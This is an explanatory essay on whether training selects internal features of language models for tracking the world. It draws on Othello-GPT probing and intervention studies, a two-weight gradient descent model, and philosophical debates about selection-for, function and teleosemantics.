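# What training selects for: evidence from language models trained on games, programs and other synthetic worlds

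## What does it mean for training to select a feature for tracking the world?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. Most language models learn from human writing, but researchers also train small ones on artificial text, such as lists of moves from board games, computer programs, or strings of symbols from a random process. Because the researchers know exactly what produced the text, they can compare the trained network's internal activity with the truth. In several of these experiments, that activity accurately represents a situation that the text never describes.

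The best-known case is Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board and turn over any enemy discs they trap in a line between two of their own. A transcript lists only the squares played, such as D6 and E3, without the colours, a picture of the board or the rules. After training, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time in games that were not in its training data. A second, much smaller program then learned to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's internal activity. At the best layer, it was wrong less than 2% of the time, compared with roughly a quarter of the time when it read from an untrained network. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Othello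 World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models and concluded that all of them had also learned the board layout.

The small program's success in reading the board from the network's internal patterns is consistent with two explanations. Training may have produced those patterns because they track the board, which makes legal moves predictable. Or training may have favoured something else, a shortcut or a by-product, and the match with the board came along with it. Philosophers of biology faced the same kind of question about hearts and eyes, and their vocabulary for it dates from the 1980s.

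### Selection for and selection of

Elliott Sober drew the distinction in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) and illustrated it with a child's toy. Another of his 1984 texts, reprinted on the blog Hodges' Model (2017), describes the toy as a closed cylinder with several plastic discs stacked inside. Each disc has round holes, large in the top disc and smaller in each disc below. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and shaking the toy sends each one down until it meets holes too small for it. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom. All balls of one size also happen to share a colour. The smallest are black in Sober's passage, but any colour will do, so suppose they are green.

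The toy selected the small balls, which were also the green ones, so there was selection *of* green balls. But there was selection *for* smallness alone, because a ball's size got it through the holes and its colour had no effect. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) tests for this by imagining a ball with only one of the two properties. A small ball of another colour would still have dropped to the bottom, but a large green one would have stuck.

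A process selects for a property when having that property causes an item to be kept or strengthened. Selection of an item or property is weaker and only requires that the process keep it, whether or not that property was the cause. In biology, being kept means surviving and reproducing, so *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) defines selection for a trait as the trait causing organisms to reproduce more successfully. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make a thumping sound. There was selection for pumping because it kept animals' ancestors alive, but only selection of the thumping, which did not help them survive.

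Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked the distinction in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). They argued that if two traits always occur together, a mindless process cannot tell them apart, so there is no fact about which one it selected for. Sober replies that this is an ordinary question about cause and correlation. Someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find out which ingredient was responsible by trying each alone. Geneticists do much the same when they disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both. Running the experiment takes a mind, but the causal fact it uncovers was already there. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) quotes a passage in which Fodor had conceded that, for the toy, the structure of the mechanism settles what it sorts for.

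That reply seems right, and it applies particularly well to machines, since the people who run a training procedure have written down every step of it. But when two properties have always occurred together, researchers have to separate them before they can tell which one was the cause.

### Functions and the frog

Philosophers also use the idea of "selection for" to explain what things are for. On the selected-effect account, an item's function is whatever it does that explains why a past selection process kept items of its kind. A heart's function, for example, is to pump blood. An item can have a function that it is unable to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can no longer secrete any. Most of the literature is about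 natural selection, though some philosophers extend the account to learning and conditioning. Whether it also extends to the training of a neural network needs a separate argument.

Teleosemantics applies this idea to representation. It holds that an inner state represents the condition it was selected to track, and misrepresents when it occurs without that condition. This is meant to explain both how a state can be about something and how it can be wrong. A theory on which a state is about whatever causes it leaves no room for error. If a small fox set off somebody's "cat" state, that state would be about cats or small foxes, so it would not be mistaken. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, uses the example of vervet monkeys' alarm calls. One call makes the other monkeys look up, which is the right response when an eagle is near. Even if most of these calls were false alarms set off by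 clouds and aeroplanes, the call would still mean "eagle", because looking up has only helped the monkeys when there was an eagle.

The theory requires "selection for" rather than "selection of". Many things may have occurred alongside eagles in the monkeys' past, and "selection of" would include them all, just as it includes the greenness of the balls.

The standard hard case is a frog that flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. A detector in its visual system fires just before it does. Most of the small, dark, moving things around the frog are flies. (Philosophers usually pretend that frogs eat only flies, which, as Artiga notes, is false but keeps the example simple.) The firing could represent *something small, dark and moving*, which is what the frog's eye responds to. This is called the near, or proximal, content because it is close to the detector along the causal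 chain. The firing could instead represent *a fly* or *food*, which is called distal content because it is further from the detector.

The frog's history seems to allow both candidates. Ancestral detectors got flies into the frog by firing at small dark moving things, and the flies fed it. Each step caused the next and helped keep the detector in the population. Neither candidate is like the thumping of the heart or the greenness of the balls, which had no effect on what was selected. The distinction between selection for and selection of is useful for ruling out such properties, but much less useful for choosing one link in a causal chain when every link contributed.

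Some philosophers have tried to choose a link by extending the test for the toy. If small dark specks had been pellets instead of flies, frogs would not have evolved a detector for them. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles. These philosophers conclude that the detector is for flies. But the same reasoning goes further, because flies mattered only as food, and food mattered only because it helped frogs survive and breed. Goode and Griffiths, whose 1995 paper Artiga discusses at length, pushed the argument to the conclusion that frogs represent *a fitness-enhancing thing*, and Artiga adds that every other creature that represents anything would then represent the same thing. Artiga thinks Goode and Griffiths misdiagnosed the fault in the argument, but agrees that it has one and that Sober's distinction does not justify the argument.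 Theories of content differ over where to stop, and without a stopping point, a similar argument would make every feature of every network represent "whatever improves the predictions".

Some marine bacteria are a simpler example. They carry tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen mud they need. The philosopher Fred Dretske asked whether the magnets indicate the mud or the magnetic field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is difficult to answer because the bacteria can detect the mud only by detecting the field, so any selection for indicating the mud was also selection for indicating the field. Othello-GPT is in a similar position, because it gets information about the board only through the list of moves.

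### What training does, and how researchers look inside

Othello-GPT receives each move as a token, which is one unit of text from a fixed list. Its list has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start). The network's only task is next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to each token that might come next, given the tokens so far.

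The loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was. For a single prediction it is

L = −ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a position has four legal moves. In the training games, according to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the choice among legal moves is random and uniform, so no network can foresee which of the four will come. The best it can do is to give each a probability of one quarter, for an average loss of ln 4, about 1.39. A network that spread its bets evenly over all 60 tokens would have a loss of ln 60, about 4.09. The gap between those two figures is what knowledge of the legal moves is worth at that point in the game.

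Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. The network's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which start out random. For each weight *w*, the computer works out how the loss would change if *w* rose slightly, and then moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂L/∂*w*,

where η sets the size of the step. Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal play for this purpose. Nothing in either formula refers to a board. The loss depends on the probabilities that come out at the end, so two networks that always give the same probabilities have the same loss, whatever goes on inside them.

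The network processes its input in layers, each of which takes in lists of numbers and passes on new ones. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and after each one, every move in the game so far has its own list of 512 numbers. These lists are the network's internal activity. A feature is a direction or pattern in that activity that varies with some property, such as whether square E6 holds a black disc.

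To find features, researchers use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from the network's internal activity. They run the network on many games, record the activity, label each record with the true board, train the probe on most of the records and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the information is present in the activity, but that alone doesn't show that the network uses it.

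Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature with an intervention, which means deliberately changing the network's internal activity to see how its output changes. Li and colleagues adjusted the activity until their probe's output showed one disc in the opposite colour and the rest of the board unchanged. They then checked whether the network's predictions matched the altered board.

Kenneth Li, the first author, later explained both methods with a thought experiment in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* A crow listens to two friends calling out their Othello moves and starts to call out legal moves of its own. On the windowsill, the friends find seeds laid out in the position of their current game. Reading the seeds corresponds to probing. One of the friends then rearranges the seeds, which corresponds to intervening, and the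 crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Li reasonably concludes that the crow relies on more than surface statistics. To explain selection, we would also need to know why the crow started laying out seeds and what about them made the habit persist.

### Why synthetic worlds suit the question

A synthetic world is a game, program or random process that the experimenter builds or chooses to generate the training text, and whose true state is known at every step. The world state is the condition of whatever the text describes at a given moment, such as the position of every disc on an Othello board. A short program can replay the moves of an Othello game and print the board, whereas nobody can write down the complete state of affairs behind a newspaper article. Researchers can therefore always train and test a probe for the Othello board against correct answers.

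The experimenter can also change how the text is made, as Sober's test requires. Li and colleagues did this to check whether their network had memorised its games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and they removed every game that began with one of them, C5, which took away a quarter of all possible games. They then trained a fresh network on 20 million of the remaining games. Its error rate was 0.02%, so stored sequences can't explain its success. The network had never seen the move sequences of the removed games, though it may have seen some of the same boards, since different orders of moves can lead to the same position.

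Besides memorised games, training could select for surface cues instead of the board. A surface cue is a simple statistic of the text, such as the last move or the move number, that a network can use to predict the next token without computing the world state. In Othello, no square is played twice, so a network that avoided repeating tokens would rule out many illegal moves without working out the colour of any disc. Surface cues are related to the board roughly as colour is related to size in Sober's toy. They go together in ordinary games, but an experimenter can look for games in which they give different predictions.

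The other contrast is much harder to test. The state function is the rule that computes the world state from the tokens seen so far. In Othello, the short replay program follows this rule. As long as the rules of the game stay fixed, the state function returns the actual board for every legal list of moves. A feature that tracks the board perfectly therefore also tracks the function's output perfectly, and no ordinary transcript can show which of the two it tracks. This case seems closer to the bacteria, which reach the mud only by following the field, than to the toy.

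Artiga points out that Sober's test cannot decide between a ball's being red and its being coloured, because no ball could be red without being coloured, so half of the comparison makes no sense. The board and the state function are not quite as tightly linked. An experimenter could change the rules partway through the data, or leave part of the game out of the transcript, so that the same moves fit different boards. But a network trained on that text would have a different history from Othello-GPT's, so we would need a further argument to infer what training favoured in Othello-GPT from what it favoured in the new network.

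## How could gradient descent favour a feature for one property rather than another?

Before asking which property training selected a feature for, we need to ask whether training selects anything at all. Sober's toy sorts many balls and natural selection works on many animals, but gradient descent works on one network. It repeatedly measures the loss and adjusts the weights slightly, without ever comparing the network with a rival and discarding the worse one.

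### One network and no rivals

The forum post *optimisation selective versus predictive* lists gradient descent as a selective process. One commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no real competition.

*Learning and Selection* (2008), a philosophy paper about whether learning is a kind of selection, supports a stricter version of this objection. It argues that selection requires repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with an environment, so that some variants leave more copies than others. Waves on a beach wear away the soft rocks and leave the hard ones, but rocks have no descendants, so the paper treats this as one-off sorting and concludes that a rock's hardness isn't *for* anything. The paper also counts something as a copy only if it shares properties with the original, was produced by the original, and would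 have lacked some of those properties if the original had lacked them.

A network after one training step plausibly meets all three conditions as a copy of the network before that step. But each network has exactly one successor, so no variant leaves more copies than another. Gradient descent also does not try out alternatives the way the pigeon does in the paper's best candidate for learning by selection. The pigeon tries many actions, gets food only when it pecks a button, and gradually pecks the button more often.

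On the other side, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as a form of artificial selection, because weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to be retained. Taken literally, this isn't quite right, since gradient descent never builds the configurations it fails to retain. They still enter the calculation, though, because each weight moves up or down depending on how a slight increase in it would change the loss. Another commenter on the forum post suggested that gradient descent selects among all the small steps it could take, which stretches the word "select" but correctly identifies the alternatives.

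*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) drops the requirement that a trait be copied to have a function. A trait can also get its function through differential retention, by lasting longer than its rivals because of something it did. Neurons do not have offspring, but some outlast others because of their shape or connections. A baby may likewise learn to use a piercing cry because it brings its father more reliably than a soft one.

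Hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, which is a problem for this view. In a later paper, Garson answers that selection takes place in a population, whose members must be of the same type and share resources, so that one member's use of a resource affects what the others can get. Two mice running for the same food pellet meet this condition, but rocks grinding against each other do not, because they share no resource. A single network is not a population in this sense, but its weights might be, if they draw on something limited.

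The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives an account that does not depend on populations, in which success for a system is defined by the outcomes that stabilised its present behaviour in the past. Natural selection can stabilise behaviour, but so can learning from feedback. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies Shea's account by treating the training of a language model as learning of this kind. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) similarly holds that language models clearly go through something like learning, and that this may be enough, though it is less clear whether they go through the relevant kind of selection.

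The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreement on how far the notion of function should extend beyond natural selection. Even without agreement, gradient descent certainly strengthens weights, and we can ask what caused a weight to grow whatever we call the process. What we call it matters more for the further claim that a feature has a function, and so can malfunction.

### A network with two weights

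The question already arises in a network with two inputs and two weights. One input, *w*, is the world state. It is +1 if, say, a certain square holds a black disc and −1 if it holds a white one. (The letter *w* stood for a weight in the previous section, but here it stands for the world.) The other input, *s*, is a surface cue, which is also +1 or −1 and agrees with *w* with probability *p*. The network has to predict *y*, which always equals *w*. Its score is

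*z* = *a*·*w* + *b*·*s*,

where *a* and *b* are the weights. A positive score favours the answer +1 and a negative score favours −1. The loss is

L = ln(1 + e^(−*yz*)).

Like Othello-GPT's loss, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, but with two possible answers instead of 60.

When the cue agrees with the world state, *yz* equals *a* + *b*. When they disagree, it equals *a* − *b*. Let E(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^*m*), which is the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer when *yz* = *m*. Averaged over all the examples, gradient descent then changes the weights at these rates:

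rate of *a* = *p*·E(*a* + *b*) + (1 − *p*)·E(*a* − *b*)

rate of *b* = *p*·E(*a* + *b*) − (1 − *p*)·E(*a* − *b*)

The formulas differ only in one sign. Every example strengthens *a*, because *w* always gives the right answer. An example strengthens *b* when the cue is right and weakens *b* when the cue is wrong.

Suppose both weights start at zero and *p* = 0.9. The network first gives each answer a probability of one half, so *a* grows at a rate of 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 and *b* at a rate of 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4. After one step of size 1, the errors are smaller, and the rates drop to about 0.31 and 0.21.

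In the long run, *a* grows without limit, though more and more slowly. The cue adds no information once the network has *w*, so we might expect *b* to shrink back to zero. Instead, it settles at a positive value. When *a* is large, E(*a* + *b*) is close to e^(−*a*−*b*) and E(*a* − *b*) is close to e^(−*a*+*b*), so *b* stops changing when

*p*·e^(−*b*) = (1 − *p*)·e^*b*, which gives *b* = ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10.

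For example, when *a* is 5 and *b* is 1.10, the network gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.2% if the cue agrees with the world state and 2% if it doesn't. The second error is about nine times as large but occurs in one ninth as many examples, so the two errors' effects on *b* almost cancel.

In this run, there is selection for tracking the world state and for tracking the cue. The cue differs from the colour of the balls in Sober's toy because raising *b* lowered the loss. The equivalent of colour would be a label on each example that the network never receives. Even if that label always matched *w*, no weight would grow because of it.

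The model is also some evidence that weights can meet Garson's condition. Both weights' growth rates depend on the same two errors, so as *a* grows and reduces them, less error remains to strengthen *b*. If the network received only the cue, *b* would reach ln 9, or about 2.20, but it reaches only half that value when the network also receives *w*. The error is a bit like the mice's food pellet, because one weight's growth leaves less of it for the other. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, quotes the psychologist Robert Rescorla on the same pattern in animal learning. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, an animal adjusts the strength of each stimulus according to the error left by all the stimuli together. The comparison with mice is loose, because a weight that grows less stays in the network. But Garson counts the baby's learning as enough, and there the soft cry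 need not disappear either.

Suppose that the cue always agrees with the world state, so *p* = 1. Both rates become E(*a* + *b*), and two weights that start at zero stay equal. If they start at different random values, as in a real network, the difference between them never changes, so any preference for one over the other comes from the random start, not the training data. If a network that started from zero is then given its first example in which *w* and *s* disagree, its score is *a* − *b* = 0, so it gives each answer a probability of 50%.

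The model so far makes the world state easy to use by supplying it as an input. Othello-GPT has to compute the board from the moves, and early in training it can't do this well. We can imitate this by giving the network *w*/5 instead of *w*, with *p* back at 0.9. The initial growth rate of *a* falls to 0.1, while that of *b* is still 0.4. Because *a* now multiplies an input one fifth as large, the world state's contribution to the score initially grows at only 0.02, one twentieth of the cue's rate.

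With steps of size 1, *b* rises to about 1.9. For roughly the first 250 steps, the network gives the cue's answer whenever the two inputs disagree. After that it gives the world state's answer, and *b* falls back towards 1.10. Someone who examined only a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) from step 100 would wrongly expect the finished network to follow the cue. In this model, the cue's early lead doesn't affect the final weights. It may do so in larger networks, which is one reason researchers run experiments with easy and hard features.

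### Which properties can training separate?

Training can separate the world state from a surface cue whenever the two disagree in the data and lead to different predictions. The speed depends on how often they disagree. With the world state at full strength again and *p* = 0.999, the initial rates are 0.5 for the world state and 0.499 for the cue. After 1,000 steps of size 1, the network gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.05% when the cue agrees with the world state, but about 31% when it doesn't. Its average loss would still be very low, because examples where they disagree are so rare.

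As Rothschild points out, gradient descent scores a network on individual examples, whereas some other methods score whole hypotheses. No step of training compares the hypothesis that the network tracks the board with the hypothesis that it tracks the last move. The difference between them affects the weights only through examples in which the two would lead to different predictions.

Ordinary Othello games contain many examples where tracking the board leads to different predictions than relying on some cues. For example, a network that only avoided repeating squares would assign probability to empty squares where a disc would trap nothing, which would increase its loss.

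Ordinary writing is often less helpful for telling which property training favours. Williams discusses language models whose internal activity for colour words partly matches how similar the colours look. The models may have learned only how people use the words, and the match could be a side effect of that usage resembling the pattern of the colours. Williams argues that the probability of words drives the weight changes in this kind of training, and that training would not penalise a likely but false continuation. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people went on writing "Warsaw", a model that predicted "Warsaw" would still be predicting well.

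This kind of gap can't arise in a synthetic game, because the current board determines which moves are legal and the next token is always one of them. A network that gets the board wrong will tend to get the next-token probabilities wrong too. Williams's point still applies in one respect, since the board affects the loss only through the tokens.

The contrast between the world state and the state function is harder to explain this way. The two-weight network could favour *w* over *s* because each had its own input and its own weight. In Othello-GPT, the network instead computes the quantity corresponding to *w* from the moves. That quantity has only one weight, whether we describe the weight as responding to the board or to the output of a function of the moves. Replacing *w* with *f*(moves) throughout the model leaves every rate and every loss unchanged. We also cannot lower *p*, because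 in a deterministic game with fixed rules the moves determine the board. An argument about different worlds that produce identical text generalises this difficulty.

The board is still part of the explanation. A network could compute countless functions of the moves, and computing the state function lowers the loss because the legal moves depend on the board. The world state therefore explains why the computation that the state function describes is helpful. The two seem more like links in the frog's causal chain than like the rival inputs *w* and *s*.

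### The objection from traits that always occur together

When *p* = 1, the world state and the cue are coextensive, meaning that they are present in exactly the same cases. Fodor thought that such cases made talk of "selection for" untenable. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes a 1990 version of this objection, which uses the frog example of flies and small, dark flying things.

*What Darwin Got Wrong*, by Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini, makes an argument that depends on counterfactuals, which Sober sets out premise by premise. If there was selection for only the first of two traits that occur together, then only the first would have spread had the traits occurred separately. For that to be true, there must be either a mind that chooses between the traits or laws about what selection favours. Natural selection has no mind, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argue that there are no such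 laws, because whether a trait helps an animal depends so heavily on circumstances.

Sober accepts that such counterfactuals must be true and that natural selection is mindless, but thinks the rest of the argument fails. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the Sun, the Moon and every star, yet there is a law of gravity. Biology also has general models that support counterfactuals. In the statistician Ronald Fisher's model, for example, there is selection for producing daughters when males outnumber females in a certain kind of population. It is also not obvious that a particular causal claim needs its own law. Mud may have caused Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo even if there are no laws about mud and battles.

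The most effective reply is still the one about cause and correlation, because Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that there can be a fact about which of two correlated traits causes animals to reproduce more. On Sober's definition, selection for a trait just means that the trait causes this, so natural selection needs no extra power to distinguish the two.

They also argued that we can say the toy sorts by size only because we know how it works inside, whereas evolutionary theory is supposed to explain traits by an animal's relations to its surroundings. (In the reply to critics that they added to the paperback of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, they compare Darwin with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner on this point.) Sober answers that the toy depends on a relation too, because a ball's size matters only relative to the size of the holes.

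A second complaint was that a sieve's purpose depends on its user, since cooks sieve flour to keep the small grains and prospectors pan for gold to keep the large ones. Sober agrees that we can describe the toy as selecting for either smallness or bigness, but either way it sorts by size and not by colour.

Even if Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini are right about evolution, gradient descent can select for one property and not another. It follows a known equation, and programmers specify the loss it minimises. The equation gives a result for every value of *p*, *a* and *b*, so it supplies the counterfactuals that their argument requires. If the cue had agreed with the world state only 90% of the time, *a* would have started growing at 0.5 and *b* at 0.4. The equation also determines what is selected for when the correlation is perfect. When *p* = 1, the two weights grow equally, each because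 its own input matches the right answer, so there is selection for both properties. The label that the network never receives is just as well correlated but has no effect.

Researchers can also rerun a network's training, whereas biologists can rarely rerun evolution. A biologist who wants to know why hearts evolved can, in principle, stop a living heart from pumping while it still thumps, or muffle the thump while it pumps, but must then infer what mattered to the animal's ancestors. Researchers can retrain a network from the same starting weights with the cue scrambled, so that *p* = 0.5. In the two-weight model, *b* would then stay at zero. Researchers can also separate the causes within the original run. At the first step with *p* = 0.9, examples in which the cue was right added 0.45 to the rate at which *b* grew, and examples in which it was wrong subtracted 0.05.

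In a real network, the equation is just as exact but harder to interpret. It describes weights and token probabilities, and a feature that tracks the board may depend on thousands of weights that changed over many steps. Researchers need probes and interventions to find out what those weights compute before they can say why the feature formed. Rerunning the training with a surface cue scrambled can then help them decide whether the feature formed because it tracks the board or because it tracks the cue. They can scramble many cues and leave the rest of the game intact, but they can't scramble the board in the same way while keeping the moves.

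## What do models trained on Othello and chess games encode and use?

In Othello, Black moves first, and a move is legal only if it traps at least one enemy disc. A trapped disc changes colour, which can happen long after a player puts it down. A network therefore can't work out the board from the last few moves alone.

### Two openings with the same ending

Letters stand for rows, starting with A at the top, and numbers stand for columns. At the start, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and White has discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black plays C5. The white disc on D5 now lies between C5 and E5, so it turns black. White answers with C4, which traps D4 against E4 and turns it white. Black then plays C3, and White's new disc on C4 turns black because it lies between C3 and C5. (D4 turns black again too, because it lies on the diagonal from C3 to E5.)

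Suppose Black starts with D6 instead, and the next two moves are again C4 and C3. Both are still legal, but Black has no disc on C5, so C4 stays white.

In Othello, after the moves C5, C4, C3, White's legal replies are B4, C6 and E6. After D6, C4, C3, they are C2, C6 and E6. The two openings are equally common in random play. A network that tracks the board can give each legal reply a probability of one third, for an average loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. A network that had only the move number and the last two moves could do no better than to give one third each to C6 and E6 and one sixth each to B4 and C2, for an average loss of about 1.33. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss by strengthening weights that help to track the colour of the disc on C4. A network could memorise openings this short, but Othello has far too many longer games to memorise.

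### What probes found in Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained two networks with the same eight-layer design, one on the 20 million random games and the other on most of a collection of about 140,000 human championship games. On new games, the championship network's top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the random-game network and 93.29% for an untrained one.

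They then tried two kinds of probe. A linear probe gives each possible state of a square (black, white or empty) a score, which is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the network's activity, and picks the state with the highest score. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer in between, so it can also combine those numbers in ways that no weighted sum can. These were the lowest error rates at any layer:

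| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Even an untrained network carries some information about which moves the players have made, so the right baseline is the probes' error rate on an untrained network. Compared with that baseline, linear probes found little, but nonlinear probes recovered almost the whole board from the network trained on random games.

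But a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, points out that the probe, rather than the model, may have computed the board. The probe can't have done this entirely by itself, because it failed on the untrained network, which gave it only scrambled information about the moves. But the trained network may have supplied features that fell short of a board, and the probe may have computed the rest. The nonlinear result therefore shows that a small program can recover the board from the trained network's activity, but not what form the information takes or whether the network uses it.

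### Editing one square

To test for use, Li and colleagues edited the activity until the probe read a board with one square changed. They did this by gradient descent, but adjusted the activity *x* and left all the weights alone:

*x* ← *x* − α · ∂L/∂*x*,

where L now measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α is the step size. They made this change at the most recent move, starting at the fourth layer and repeating it at every later one. A change at one layer alone was less effective, because later layers also draw on activity from earlier moves that still fits the real board. In one example, the layer after the first edit partly restored the disc's original colour. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activity to scratch paper on which many layers build up the board while also using it, and notes that even an edit at one layer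 had some effect.

The researchers scored each edit by comparing the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board allowed seven legal moves, they took the network's seven most probable moves and counted as errors every illegal move on that list and every legal move missing from it. Across 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edits and 2.68 without them, scored against the altered board in both cases.

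Another 1,000 cases used altered boards that no legal game can reach. The average there was even lower, at 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. No training game had led to those boards, so the network can't have memorized the right replies. The trained network evidently uses the activity that the probe reads, roughly as Othello's rules require.

Li and colleagues then edited each square of a position in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's top move changed. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, which makes sense because strong players consider the whole board when choosing among legal moves.

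Later researchers have used similar edits as a standard test. *MetaOthello* (2026), for example, applies them to new networks that learned several variants of the game.

### Mine, yours and empty

Li and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. A year later, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. They relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, so a black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. With these labels, a linear probe read 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with at most about 75% when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty".

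A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let *t* be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when *m* and *t* have the same sign, and white when they differ. Suppose a network's activity contains *m* and *t*, and a linear probe tries to detect black discs with the weighted sum

*um* + *vt* + *k*.

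The sum has to be positive when *m* and *t* are both +1 and when they are both −1. Adding those two cases gives 2*k* > 0. The sum also has to be negative in the two cases where the signs differ, and adding those gives 2*k* < 0. No weights can satisfy both. A nonlinear probe can produce this pattern of signs, so Li and colleagues' probe probably translated "mine" and "yours" into black and white itself. That translation is much simpler than working out which discs have flipped, which largely answers the worry that the probe had computed the board.

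Labelling discs as "mine" and "yours" also simplifies the rules. A move is legal if it traps some of "yours" between the new disc and one of "mine", whichever colour is moving. A network that labelled them black and white would need a separate version of this rule for each player.

The new labels also made the interventions simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square, multiplied by a constant, to the activity at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, about the same as the older method's 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc left an average of 0.02 errors. Without an edit, the averages were about 2.7. Adding the probe directions would be unlikely to produce such accurate results if they didn't match something the network used.

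The network therefore encoded a different variable from the one researchers first looked for. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. A person watching the game would describe the board in terms of black and white, and if Li and colleagues had tried only linear probes for those labels, they might have concluded that the network encoded very little about the board. A weak probe result can mean that the information is absent or that the labels are wrong. We also can't ask whether training selected a feature for tracking a property until we have identified the right property.

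Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-tested Li and colleagues' network to see how much of each probe's score depends on flips. As a baseline, Garg predicted the board without the network, using only whether a player had placed a disc on each square, which player it was and how many moves ago. These facts describe the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. The baseline got about 80% of squares right, mostly because empty squares are easy. A linear probe for black, white and empty scored only 74.5%, so its score is no evidence that the network computes flips. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and empty scored about 99% and closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Garg's test supports the original claim about the board, but mainly under the "mine" and "yours" labels that Nanda and colleagues introduced.

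Nanda and colleagues also found some of the steps by which the network computes the board. Attention heads are the parts of the network that bring information from earlier moves to the current one. Some draw only on moves by the player about to move, and others only on the opponent's. After the first set of attention heads, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. A linear probe could also detect which discs the latest move had flipped. When the researchers subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, the average number of errors, measured against the board without that flip, fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The network therefore uses information about flips as well as the resulting board, although this edit worked less well than those on "mine", "yours" and "empty".

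### Information that is present but not used

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, independently found that linear probes can read the board from a network's activations when the pieces are labelled "mine" and "yours". In their eight-layer network, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the last. They also trained smaller networks, and even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes recovered much of the board from one-layer networks, about as accurately as from the first layer of deeper ones.

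Their interventions compared two possible next moves in the same game. They gave the network one move, edited its activity to match the board the other move would have produced, and checked whether its predictions now resembled those it made after the other move. In the eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, where the probes were near their most accurate. In the one-layer networks, the edits had no useful effect. A four-layer network with one attention head behaved like the eight-layer one.

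These results show that a board can be present in a network's activity without being used at that point. One-layer networks contain a readable, though imperfect, board, but changing it doesn't change their moves in the expected way. This is probably because the probe reads the activity after the only layer, when the only remaining step is a weighted sum that turns the activity into scores for moves. A weighted sum can't check whether a line of enemy discs ends in one of the player's own. Something similar may happen in the last two layers of the large network. By then it has probably already used the board to work out the legal moves, though the board is still present in the activity. The failure of an edit late in the network is therefore not evidence that earlier layers ignore the board.

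The network's use of its encoded board also varies during a game. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which their probe got every square right and the earliest layer at which the network's most probable moves were exactly the legal ones. From about move 30, the network sometimes had the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Near the end, most of the board is full and a larger share of the empty squares are legal, so a network may be able to find the legal moves from a few simple facts. However, edits to the encoded board still worked in the second half, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The network therefore seems to have more than one way of predicting legal moves, at least one of which uses the encoded board.

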